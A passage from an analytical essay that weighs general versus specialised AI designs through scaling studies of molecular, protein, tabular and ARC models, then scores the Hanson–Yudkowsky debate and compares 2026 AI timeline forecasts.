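| 1 | 20% | 9.3 times | 0% | none |
| 1,000 | 20% | 9.3 times | 13% | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 9.3 times | 24% | 16 times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20% | 9.3 times | 34% | 63 times |

A fixed percentage cut in error saves so much data here because error falls so slowly as data grows. If error fell as D^−0.5, a 20 per cent cut would be equivalent to only about 1.6 times as much data. Specialised work therefore saves the most data in domains where error falls most slowly with added data.

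Sutton's third premise instead describes a specialised design whose performance levels off. This can happen if the built-in knowledge is slightly wrong. Suppose it cuts the reducible error by 20 per cent but adds an error of 0.05 that no amount of data can remove. The specialised design then leads the general one until the data has grown about a millionfold. If the added error is 0.1, it leads only until the data has grown about a thousandfold.

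The effect of built-in knowledge therefore depends heavily on whether it is exact. Valuing a queen at nine pawns is a useful approximation, but a chess program that can't depart from it will eventually play worse as a result. A network built to give a molecule the same energy however it is rotated loses no accuracy, no matter how much data it has, because that rule is exact.

We can't tell which kind of advantage a design has from a comparison at one scale. For example, we would need to compare KataGo with its rivals at several levels of strength to know whether its saving in computation grows.

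### Networks with physical symmetry

When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this behaviour built in, while an ordinary network has to learn it, often from rotated copies of the training examples (data augmentation).

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one that was otherwise as similar as possible. The networks received the positions of 3 to 10 solid objects at two moments and predicted their positions at a third, after any collisions. Training computation ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations.

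The ordinary transformer's error fell as C^−0.268, where C is the computation, and the equivariant transformer's fell as C^−0.236. The difference between these exponents is within the uncertainty. The equivariant transformer had about half the error at every level of computation, so its advantage looks like a constant factor. The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the computation to halve its error, according to its fitted curve.

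That figure probably exaggerates the practical saving, because graphics processors ran the equivariant network less efficiently, and two networks with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time. With little data, the equivariant network had a much larger lead, but augmentation removed it when the ordinary transformer could train on the same examples thousands of times. The ordinary transformer also had some domain knowledge built in, since Brehmer and colleagues forced both networks to move each object as a rigid whole, which improved the results substantially.

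In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a growing advantage instead. They trained four kinds of message-passing network, in which nearby atoms exchange information, on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent for computation | Exponent for data |
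|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 0.31 |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| eSEN | More detailed rotating quantities | 0.403 | 0.75 |

By these fits, ten times as much computation cuts the plain network's error by 28 per cent and eSEN's by 60 per cent, so the ratio between their errors grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase. Augmentation stopped the plain network from memorising a small data set, but it left the network's exponent at about 0.14 and did not make up the difference.

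If this result held for general designs as a class, it would be a serious problem for Sutton, because built-in knowledge would become more valuable as computation increased. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry, and the plain one performed worse when made deeper, which suggests it was a poor design in other respects. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had left out ordinary transformers because these became unstable in training at larger sizes.

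Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, gave an ordinary transformer, the design used in language models, the positions and types of atoms without telling it which atoms were neighbours. They trained a billion-parameter version on four million examples and compared it with a six-million-parameter version of eSEN, using the same data and the same amount of training computation for both. The transformer's accuracy was competitive, and it trained and ran faster despite having more than 150 times as many parameters, because current chips and software are well suited to transformers.

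The transformer also learned much of the physics that engineers usually build in. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it. In the early layers, attention between atoms fell off at distances between 6 and 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is about the cutoff engineers set in specialised networks. So the plain network's poor slope in the earlier study may come more from its message-passing design than from its lack of symmetry. However, one comparison at a single budget can't establish that the transformer's slope is as good as eSEN's.

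#### Which symmetries can a network learn?

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many altered copies of an example a network would need to see:

- For mirror images, one extra copy is enough.
- For rotations, about 20,000 copies cover the possible orientations finely enough. A large data set already contains many similar groups of atoms facing different ways.
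- For the order in which the atoms are listed, 30 neighbouring atoms have 30! possible orders, or about 10^32.
- For movement through open space, the number of possible positions has no limit.

They therefore left rotation for their network to learn but built in the other large symmetries. Their largest version has 730 million parameters. On a standard test of finding stable materials, where 1 is a perfect score, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, the best equivariant network. It also predicted crystal vibrations better than eSEN. It needed more passes through the training data than published equivariant networks, but each pass took less compute.

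The counts are a useful guide to difficulty but not a strict limit. Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer an artificial order of atoms, and found that shuffling it changed the predicted energy by less than 5 per cent of the model's usual error. The network can have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so it must have generalised from those. It would still be odd to make a network learn this symmetry, since a transformer has it automatically when it isn't given an order.

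Leaving a symmetry out can also cause errors that don't show up in an average score. Bigi and colleagues started from a highly symmetrical but unstable crystal of titanium. An equivariant network preserves the crystal's symmetry, but their network, which doesn't have symmetry built in, let the crystal collapse into a different structure. This may help someone looking for stable materials, but it can cause errors in an automatic program that relies on the symmetry being preserved. Averaging predictions over many rotations reduced the problem, and adjusting the forces to respect the crystal's symmetry removed it.

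Their final network still has a physical law built in. It calculates forces from the energy, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. Networks that predict forces directly run two to three times as fast, but often do worse in practical calculations even when their test scores are equally good. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes the choice between built-in and learned equivariance as an ongoing debate.

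### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes about as accurately as experiments could determine them, and it did so with a highly specialised design:

- It searches for related proteins and lines up their sequences. Amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution, so the alignment contains clues about the shape.
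- It keeps a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids.
- It revises each pair's entry by looking at a third amino acid, because the distances between three points have to form a triangle.
- The part that produces the final shape has rotation and movement through space built in.

DeepMind removed some of this built-in knowledge in AlphaFold 3 (2024). *SeedFold* (2025) notes that the part that produces the shape is now a transformer without the built-in symmetries. AlphaFold 3 still kept the table of pairs and the triangle step. SeedFold enlarged this design and beat AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and on pairs of proteins that bind together. Widening the network helped more than deepening it.

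*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, went further by dropping the alignment, the table and the triangles and using standard transformer layers throughout. Its largest model has three billion parameters. The results table gives average scores on two sets of proteins, where 1 means a perfect match with the true shape. CASP14 is the harder set.

| System | Aligned sequences | Table of pairs | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
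|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but fell well behind on the harder one, CASP14. ESMFold, an earlier system from Meta, has a specialised network but uses no alignment of related sequences, and it did slightly worse than SimpleFold on CASP14. So AlphaFold 2's lead there probably comes mostly from the related sequences, which provide extra information about each protein, and much less from the table and triangles.

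Scaling improved SimpleFold slowly. Its score on CASP14 rose from 0.674 with 360 million parameters to 0.720 with three billion, although the largest model also trained on about four times as many structures as the smaller ones. The gain was about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and at that rate SimpleFold would need nearly a trillion parameters to match AlphaFold 2.

SimpleFold also relies heavily on the specialised systems it competes with. It trained on about 8.7 million structures, but only about 160,000 came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted nearly all the rest. SimpleFold shows that a plain network can learn what specialised ones have learned, but not that it could have reached the same level from the experimental structures alone. It also uses a separate protein language model with three billion parameters, and a training penalty for errors in the distances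 between nearby atoms.

### Tables of data

Boosted trees were for many years the best method for ordinary tables, such as a bank's loan records. The method adds together hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on 45 data sets and found that trees still outperformed the networks on tables of around 10,000 rows.

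One of their explanations is that rotation symmetry, which helps with molecules, hurts with tables. Some common networks learn equally well if we rotate the data, which for a table means replacing its columns with mixtures of them. Age and income are each meaningful, but a mixture of the two usually isn't. Trees consider one column at a time, so they keep this information. A symmetry is useful only if the domain has it, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect.

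TabPFN, a transformer from Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg, changed the comparison. The group trained it on more than 100 million artificial tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. It reads a new table as a language model reads a prompt, and fills in the missing answers without further training. In *Nature* in January 2025, the group reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning. A version from November 2025 handled 50,000 rows.

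A single trained network can therefore replace separate tuning for loans, hospital records and airline delays, which is a clear gain in generality. But TabPFN's design is still specific to tables, unlike a language model's. Its layers look along the rows and columns in turn, and its developers built their assumptions about tables into the program that generates the artificial tables it trains on. Boosted trees remain a reasonable choice for very large tables, where a company has enough data of its own and TabPFN needs a lot of memory.

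### Small networks for grid puzzles

In each ARC puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a network for these puzzles that has only seven million parameters and refines its answer by running the same two layers many times. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC's first version and 8 per cent in the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, solved 37 and 5 per cent.

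The small network's advantage over Gemini came partly from knowledge of the puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on the example pairs from the test puzzles and made about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. Most ARC rules still work after such changes, so this is another use of symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined an earlier small network with a supposedly brain-like design and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well. Repeatedly improving answers during training mattered more than the design.

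Other general models were already ahead of the small network when Jolicoeur-Martineau published it. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July 2025, solved about 67 per cent of the first version and 16 per cent of the second. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 90 per cent of the first version and 54 per cent of the second. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 per cent on the second version in February 2026. The small network did remarkably well for its size, but it never led the best general models. (The companies may also have trained their general models on similar puzzles.)

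The result was different in the foundation's 2025 contest, which limited spending. The winning team solved 24 per cent of the second version for about 20 cents a puzzle, using a small language model it had trained on artificial ARC puzzles. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $16 a puzzle, so the specialised system would still have been the better choice for anyone with thousands of puzzles and a small budget.

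### Conditions that favour each side

Built-in knowledge most clearly beats a general design when data is scarce. The car company with ten thousand crash tests could use a specialised design that cuts its error by 20 per cent. If error falls as D^−0.1, a general design would need about 83,000 more tests to achieve the same cut. At an illustrative $50,000 each, those tests would cost more than $4 billion, far more than a team of engineers. Even approximate knowledge is worth building in, because the company will never have enough data for a general design to catch up.

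Cheap simulation shifts the advantage to a general design. If a good simulator could produce a crash for a dollar, the same 83,000 tests would cost less than one engineer's salary. Cheap self-play games helped general designs in Go and chess, and artificial tables helped TabPFN in much the same way.

Exact symmetries are safe to build in at any scale, but some help more than others. A car and its mirror image have almost the same drag, and a network can learn this from one mirrored copy of each example. Building it in therefore helps at most as much as doubling the data, which on the same curve would cut the error by about 7 per cent. Building in rotation in three dimensions helps more, though large networks can now learn it well. Invariance to the order of a list is almost always worth building in, since it requires no extra work in a transformer.

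Limits on computing power or response time favour specialised designs, even where a general one can reach a higher score. These limits can apply to training, as at a university with a few graphics processors, or to use, as in a car chip that has to answer in milliseconds. A general model may still help in such cases by producing examples to train a small specialised one. SimpleFold is an example of the reverse, a general model trained on examples that specialised models produced.

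The car company would probably combine the two approaches. It could train a general network on millions of simulated crashes and then correct it with the real ones. But the simulator also relies on approximate knowledge, for example about how steel tears. If it makes the same error every time, more simulated crashes won't remove that error, and only the scarce real tests can show how large it is.

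## Whose position does the record favour, and what can forecasters infer?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things, and each was right about some. The most detailed attempt to score them is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, in which 1a3orn went through the published debate claim by claim in 2023. Five claims seemed fairly easy to call. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end and that AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, though the second counted for little because both men had been very unsure about dates. Hanson was right that AI systems would share what they learned, that improvements in one project would help others, and that computing power would matter a great deal. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that a reader who gave Cyc enough weight could call it a draw.

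Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had divided the credit differently a year earlier, in the comments on Jotto999's post about forecasting records. He thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether engineering would be general or specific to each domain, while Hanson looked typical of the time. But he thought Yudkowsky's scenario of a small group overtaking the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008. AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and their results depended more on scale and engineering than on clever ideas.

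Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, agreed in 2022 that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on having many separate modules. He still thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a few deep insights.

| Claim | 1a3orn | Christiano | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design can cover many domains without special engineering | Nobody clearly made it | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, in part |
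| Hand-coded knowledge is a poor route to AI | Yudkowsky | Not scored | Yudkowsky |
| AI needs a great deal of human content | Hanson, slightly | Not scored | Hanson |
| Computing power is central to progress | Hanson | Hanson | Hanson |
| Large projects will lead, not small teams | Not scored | Hanson | Hanson |

### Generality, content and the size of projects

Hanson's forecasts show how much he relied on domains being separate. To estimate when AI would reach human level, he asked researchers how far their fields had come in the past 20 years, then projected the same pace forward. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, put progress towards human-level analogical reasoning at 5 per cent. At that pace, reaching human level would take 400 years in total. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it got nine right.

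The model solved letter puzzles, which are only a small part of analogical reasoning, without anyone building a system for analogies, and Hanson's method could not allow for that. If one design can improve in many fields at once, the past pace of each field's specialists is a poor guide to future progress. Of the five claims, the record favours Yudkowsky most clearly on this one, and the mathematical results of 2026 have strengthened his case, although it is doubtful that he stated the claim in 2008.

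He was also right about hand-coded facts, but his point doesn't apply to all built-in knowledge. The symmetries in neural networks for molecules are hand-coded too, and they can still greatly reduce the amount of training data needed.

1a3orn gave Hanson only a fraction of a point on human content. 1a3orn noted that developers trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people had written, and that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited more people with work on the data (18) than with work on the architecture. 1a3orn also gave the example of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but was mistaken in saying that it had needed human data to get started.

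The evidence for Hanson's view has become stronger since then, because companies now pay bankers and lawyers to produce content that the internet lacks. Christiano had predicted in 2021 that developers would collect much larger datasets on human behaviour as the economic stakes rose. Still, language models got most of their content from text people had already written, as Yudkowsky had assumed a capable AI could.

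In the same discussion, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued about the size of projects. Habryka thought that OpenAI had employed only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and that a handful of them had done most of the important work. He expected groups of about ten to keep advancing the frontier, because small teams often beat large ones in software. Christiano replied that even fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but that it was nowhere near taking over the world, and that newer projects were already too big for ten people to match.

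Ten months later, Zack Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had become less confident in small teams, though he still expected some to stay within a year of the frontier. Events since then favour Christiano even more. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, and the Associated Press called it the biggest ever.

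### Computing power or better algorithms?

1a3orn's main example of the power of hardware is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current period of AI in 2012. Its method was mostly old, but its builders wrote code for graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computation used in training then doubled every six months until 2020. That is about a 65,000-fold increase over eight years. Yudkowsky had thought even a 1996 desktop computer might be enough to run a human-level mind, so someone who shared his view would have been very surprised by this growth.

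Yudkowsky later said that recent progress had needed so much computation because of researchers' limits, not because computer science required it. This may be true, but it doesn't help his record as a forecaster, because a forecast had to allow for the limits of the people who would build AI.

More recent figures are better for Yudkowsky. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports him as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

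The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, found something similar when Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason and guessed that the main cause was the use of AI in research.

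So ideas matter more, compared with hardware, than 1a3orn allowed in 2023. But Yudkowsky also expected the ideas to be few and deep, and that part of his view has gained less support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which is how Hanson thought most technologies advance. We can't tell from a sixfold yearly gain alone whether it came from one large discovery or dozens of small ones.

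Yudkowsky's estimate of how little hardware a mind needs is harder to score. A 2008 desktop that performed 50 billion operations a second would take about 60 million years to perform 10²⁶. However, he was estimating what it would take to run a mind, not to train one, and he was describing what was possible. If algorithms kept getting six times as efficient every year, ten more years would reduce 60 million years of work to about one, though nobody can assume the trend will last that long. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so better algorithms may themselves depend on plenty of it. Yudkowsky's existence claim about the desktop has therefore not been refuted, but the typical-case forecast that people would naturally draw from it was wrong for at least a dozen years.

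### Who would have been less surprised?

1a3orn gave each claim to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by later events. Davis had criticised this way of judging in a 2022 comment below Jotto999's post. He argued that language models counted against Hanson, but warned that the exercise was too subjective to count as a forecasting record. Someone who can rationalise a view can almost as easily rationalise the claim that its followers were "less surprised".

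The result also depends on how a judge divides up the claims. Of the five that 1a3orn found easy to call, Hanson leads three to two. But two of his wins have the same cause: developers settled on similar designs, which made both trained networks and improvements to them easy to share. 1a3orn says the second issue mirrors the first. If we count them as one, the score is tied at two each.

Wording also affects the verdict. 1a3orn simplified Yudkowsky's view of content to "human content is crap". GPT-4 would surprise anyone who believed that, but it would be much less surprising to someone who believed that a good general learner could pick up human knowledge by reading. Both are fair readings of parts of the debate, and neither comes with a probability, so a judge can count the same event for either man.

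*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes more broadly that forecasters should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. Hanson used ordinary economics to correctly predict that AI designs would converge, while Yudkowsky relied on new ideas about brains and evolution and misjudged the role of hardware. The advice is sensible, but Hanson's economics also led him to expect that a broad range of abilities would need a correspondingly large number of separate innovations. Ideas that have successfully predicted how technologies spread may be less reliable for predicting how a learning system works.

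Forecasts by two people on the same question avoid most of these problems. In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky both estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Christiano first said less than 4 per cent, then raised his figure to 8 per cent after looking through some old problems. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, answering a stricter version of the question, gave about 8 per cent and a median date of 2039.

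Two companies' models reached the gold standard in 2025, so an observer should have at least doubled the odds she gave to Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. This update is modest because both men had thought the event unlikely. It also concerns only the speed of progress in mathematics, and there is no forecast from Hanson to compare. But anyone can check the update without deciding what either man really meant.

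Jotto999 wanted forecasters to build a public record of properly scored forecasts on many such questions. He wrote that a good record on questions about the next three years might not carry over to the next thirty, but that a person without one has less reason to expect success at either.

### Did GPT-6 test Yudkowsky's suspicion?

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he suspected that "Stack More Layers alone" would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence. He reasoned that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that its training did not reach the deeper problem-solving methods that let people apply the same reasoning to stone axes and theorems (Ngo and Yudkowsky).

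The word "alone" makes this suspicion a conditional forecast about what would happen if OpenAI only added layers to GPT-3. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but it also added reinforcement learning on long problems, tools and many other changes. Because the condition was not met, Astra cannot show whether the forecast was right or wrong, even if it is a true AGI.

The nearest thing to a test is GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models before it and predicted text better. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models by their loss on a set of text kept out of training, where lower is better, and by their score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives the figures:

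| Model | Loss in predicting text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 predict text about as well as GPT-4o, but developers gave them much more reinforcement learning. That went with gains of 15.5 and 22 points, while better text prediction went with a gain of only 10 points for GPT-4.5. Three Claude models from 2024 and 2025 show the same thing. Their losses were almost identical, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion, since the larger gains came from something other than more layers. It is weak evidence, however, because GPT-4.5 was only one step up in scale, and he was talking about several.

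OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives much more credit to text prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, he attributes most of modern models' intelligence to one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. He says later methods such as reinforcement learning mainly bring out abilities that are already there. On OpenAI's main measure, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the abilities in mathematics and computer security that appeared in 2026 came with losses below 0.8.

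If Pachocki is right, adding layers may have contributed more than Yudkowsky expected, and reinforcement learning may only have made the results visible. The history of the losses doesn't show which account is right. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. It then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, while developers were also improving the later stages of training. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Better data or a better design can also lower the loss, so even the recent fall may not have come from extra layers.

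A cleaner test would be to train a far larger network on text prediction alone, then see what it could do with suitable prompts. No company has a good commercial reason to stop at text prediction when reinforcement learning adds so much.

The test would also need an agreed definition of true AGI. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 can't provide one, because in Yudkowsky's view a great mathematical result need not show the kind of depth he thought GPT-3 lacked. He told Ngo in the same conversation that a shallow mind might prove a famous open conjecture by combining a vast memory with a deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but he couldn't rule it out under his model of intelligence.

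His diagnosis looks fairly good when judged separately from his forecast. He said that training on text left out something important, and developers made large gains when they trained models to solve long problems. But he did not predict how little redesign this would need, since the new training used the same transformer architecture.

### Should forecasters now expect more than they do?

Yudkowsky's arguments for generality turned out to be too cautious. Someone might infer that today's forecasts are probably also too cautious, and that AI will probably become more general, and sooner, than most forecasters think.

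The best support for this is that people have kept underestimating AI. The olympiad forecasts were too low in 2021, and forecasters made a similar mistake in 2026. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. METR then estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Its uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's upper figure was only just consistent with it. These specialists guessed low even after seeing years of surprisingly fast progress. However, METR measured well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and the speed-up may be smaller for other work.

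The fact that Yudkowsky set only a minimum gives much less support. A minimum allows higher results equally whether current forecasts are too low or too high. Suppose a forecaster expected one architecture to reach expert level in 40 of 100 domains, and it reached that level in 70. She has since raised her forecast for the next system to 75, which already accounts for her error. She shouldn't add another 30 for the same error, which would raise her forecast to 105, more than the total number of domains.

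Past errors also tend to share causes. If 20 forecasts were each equally likely to be too low or too high, independently of the others, the odds against all 20 being too low would be about a million to one, so that result would be strong evidence of bias. But if all 20 were too low because language models improved with scale more than people had expected, they would be about as much evidence of bias as one low forecast. The actual record is somewhere between these two cases. Surprises about translation, programming and olympiad problems involved similar networks and the same few companies, so counting them separately overstates how often forecasters have been independently wrong.

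Some of Yudkowsky's critics also object to the idea of an axis from Hanson to Yudkowsky, with reality beyond Yudkowsky's end. They think deep learning mostly differs from both positions in ways the axis doesn't capture, and that it contradicts both men. Systems proved more general and simpler in design than Yudkowsky had argued, but they also needed a huge amount of human writing and far more hardware than he had expected. A forecaster who extrapolated further in his direction would have predicted even more general systems that needed very little of either. The choice of quantity to extrapolate matters because Yudkowsky's position on hardware was already too extreme.

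The inference also assumes that whatever caused the earlier surprises will continue. Suppose a developer's training computation triples each year while its algorithms become six times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as an 18-fold increase in computation each year. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of that total and hardware stopped growing, progress would slow to about 62 per cent of its former pace. This assumes the algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but researchers who couldn't get more computers for their experiments might find fewer improvements. METR's finding suggests that slower growth in training runs would not have prevented Anthropic's recent acceleration, but it doesn't show what would happen if computing power for research stopped growing too.

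In 2021 Yudkowsky said that because scaling had worked so well without self-improvement, he could imagine a system reaching human level or somewhat above it by scaling alone. This made it more plausible to him that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any runaway self-improvement began. The success of scaling therefore raised his estimate of how capable AI would become without improving itself, but it also made him less confident that AI would pass quickly from useful to overwhelming, a change that the phrase "reality was more extreme" leaves out.

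### Is a simpler general design still to be found?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, thinks the most general architecture has not yet appeared. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it. He thinks developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

His evidence is a version of the argument from the human brain that focuses on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes the cortex as a nearly uniform learning system that has about 100 million repeating units and starts out close to random.

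Byrnes expects that nobody will have to adapt such a system to each new industry, because a copy of it could learn a field such as industrial design for itself, as a person does. Economists, by contrast, expect people to do the adapting, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it. Byrnes guesses that the system could learn from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics processor. He thinks that once it had done anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, and he would not be surprised if it took none. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

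Like Yudkowsky's argument from the brain, this argument supports the claim that a more general and more efficient learner is possible. The figures for hardware and research time need further premises, including that a brain-like system would not become useful until it was nearly finished. Byrnes defends this premise by comparison with AlphaZero. He says engineers needed a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but hardly any more to take it far beyond. Language models had an easier start because they could imitate human text, but he thinks this imitation also limits how far they can go.

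Critics replied that people would find a weak version of the new design before an efficient one. Companies with large data centres could run the weak version at great expense, or combine it with language models, so it would be useful well before it could run on a gaming processor. One critic also noted that the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed years to get from that core to today's systems. The same critic estimated that taking a program like AlphaZero from a skilled human's level to far above the best humans would require 30 to 300 times as much computation, an increase the critic called very small in some ways but not that small in others.

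Another critic pointed out that evolution works through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method probably consists of many parts that help on their own. Someone replied that the steam engine also developed gradually, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that the brain has many useful parts, but he thinks AI researchers already know most of them and that the cortex is the one they are missing.

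Byrnes's argument depends on his forecast that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools and search engines, and never become autonomous researchers like people. Parts of that forecast have held up poorly. A little over a year later, general models were solving open problems in mathematics with little help, and METR named AI as the likely main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He can still point to work that models don't do alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Byrnes set an even higher standard, an AI that founds a company and builds its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help.

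Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even if Byrnes is right about language models, the next design may come soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. In its usual form, if the last discovery was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years for the next one is a / (a + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important discovery within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in about five years.

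The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but Alexander applies it to two discoveries he picked because they succeeded. He also doubts that a new design would cause a sharp break in progress. Companies would probably turn to one only when language models stopped improving, and progress would then continue at about the same rate. On this view, a forecaster can extrapolate from present trends without knowing which architecture will continue them. Byrnes expects a simpler design to break those trends completely, and nobody can test that until somebody finds the design.

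### Two forecasts from 2026

Forecasters in 2026 still disagreed by decades about when AI would match people across the full range of mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. The update's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

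For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and experienced forecasters about a different milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record on earlier questions, chose 2047.

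Some of the gap comes from the word "every". Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and AI has a 99 per cent chance of having reached the required level in each by a certain date. The chance that it has reached that level in all 300 is about 5 per cent if success in one occupation is independent of success in the others, but 99 per cent if one general ability determines success in all of them. Two forecasters could agree about each occupation and still give dates decades apart, because they disagree about how general the system will be.

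The AI Futures Project's forecast needs less generality at first, because an AI could replace the best AI researchers while still being poor at law or accounting. To get from there to virtually all tasks in about a year, the AI would have to either transfer its skill to other fields or do the domain-specific work itself, building the training environments and finding the data that people now provide. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This is much better evidence that AI will replace researchers than that it will go on to do virtually all tasks within about a year. Building environments is still among the tasks OpenAI's agents do worst, and a faster AI researcher still has to wait for crash tests and clinical trials.

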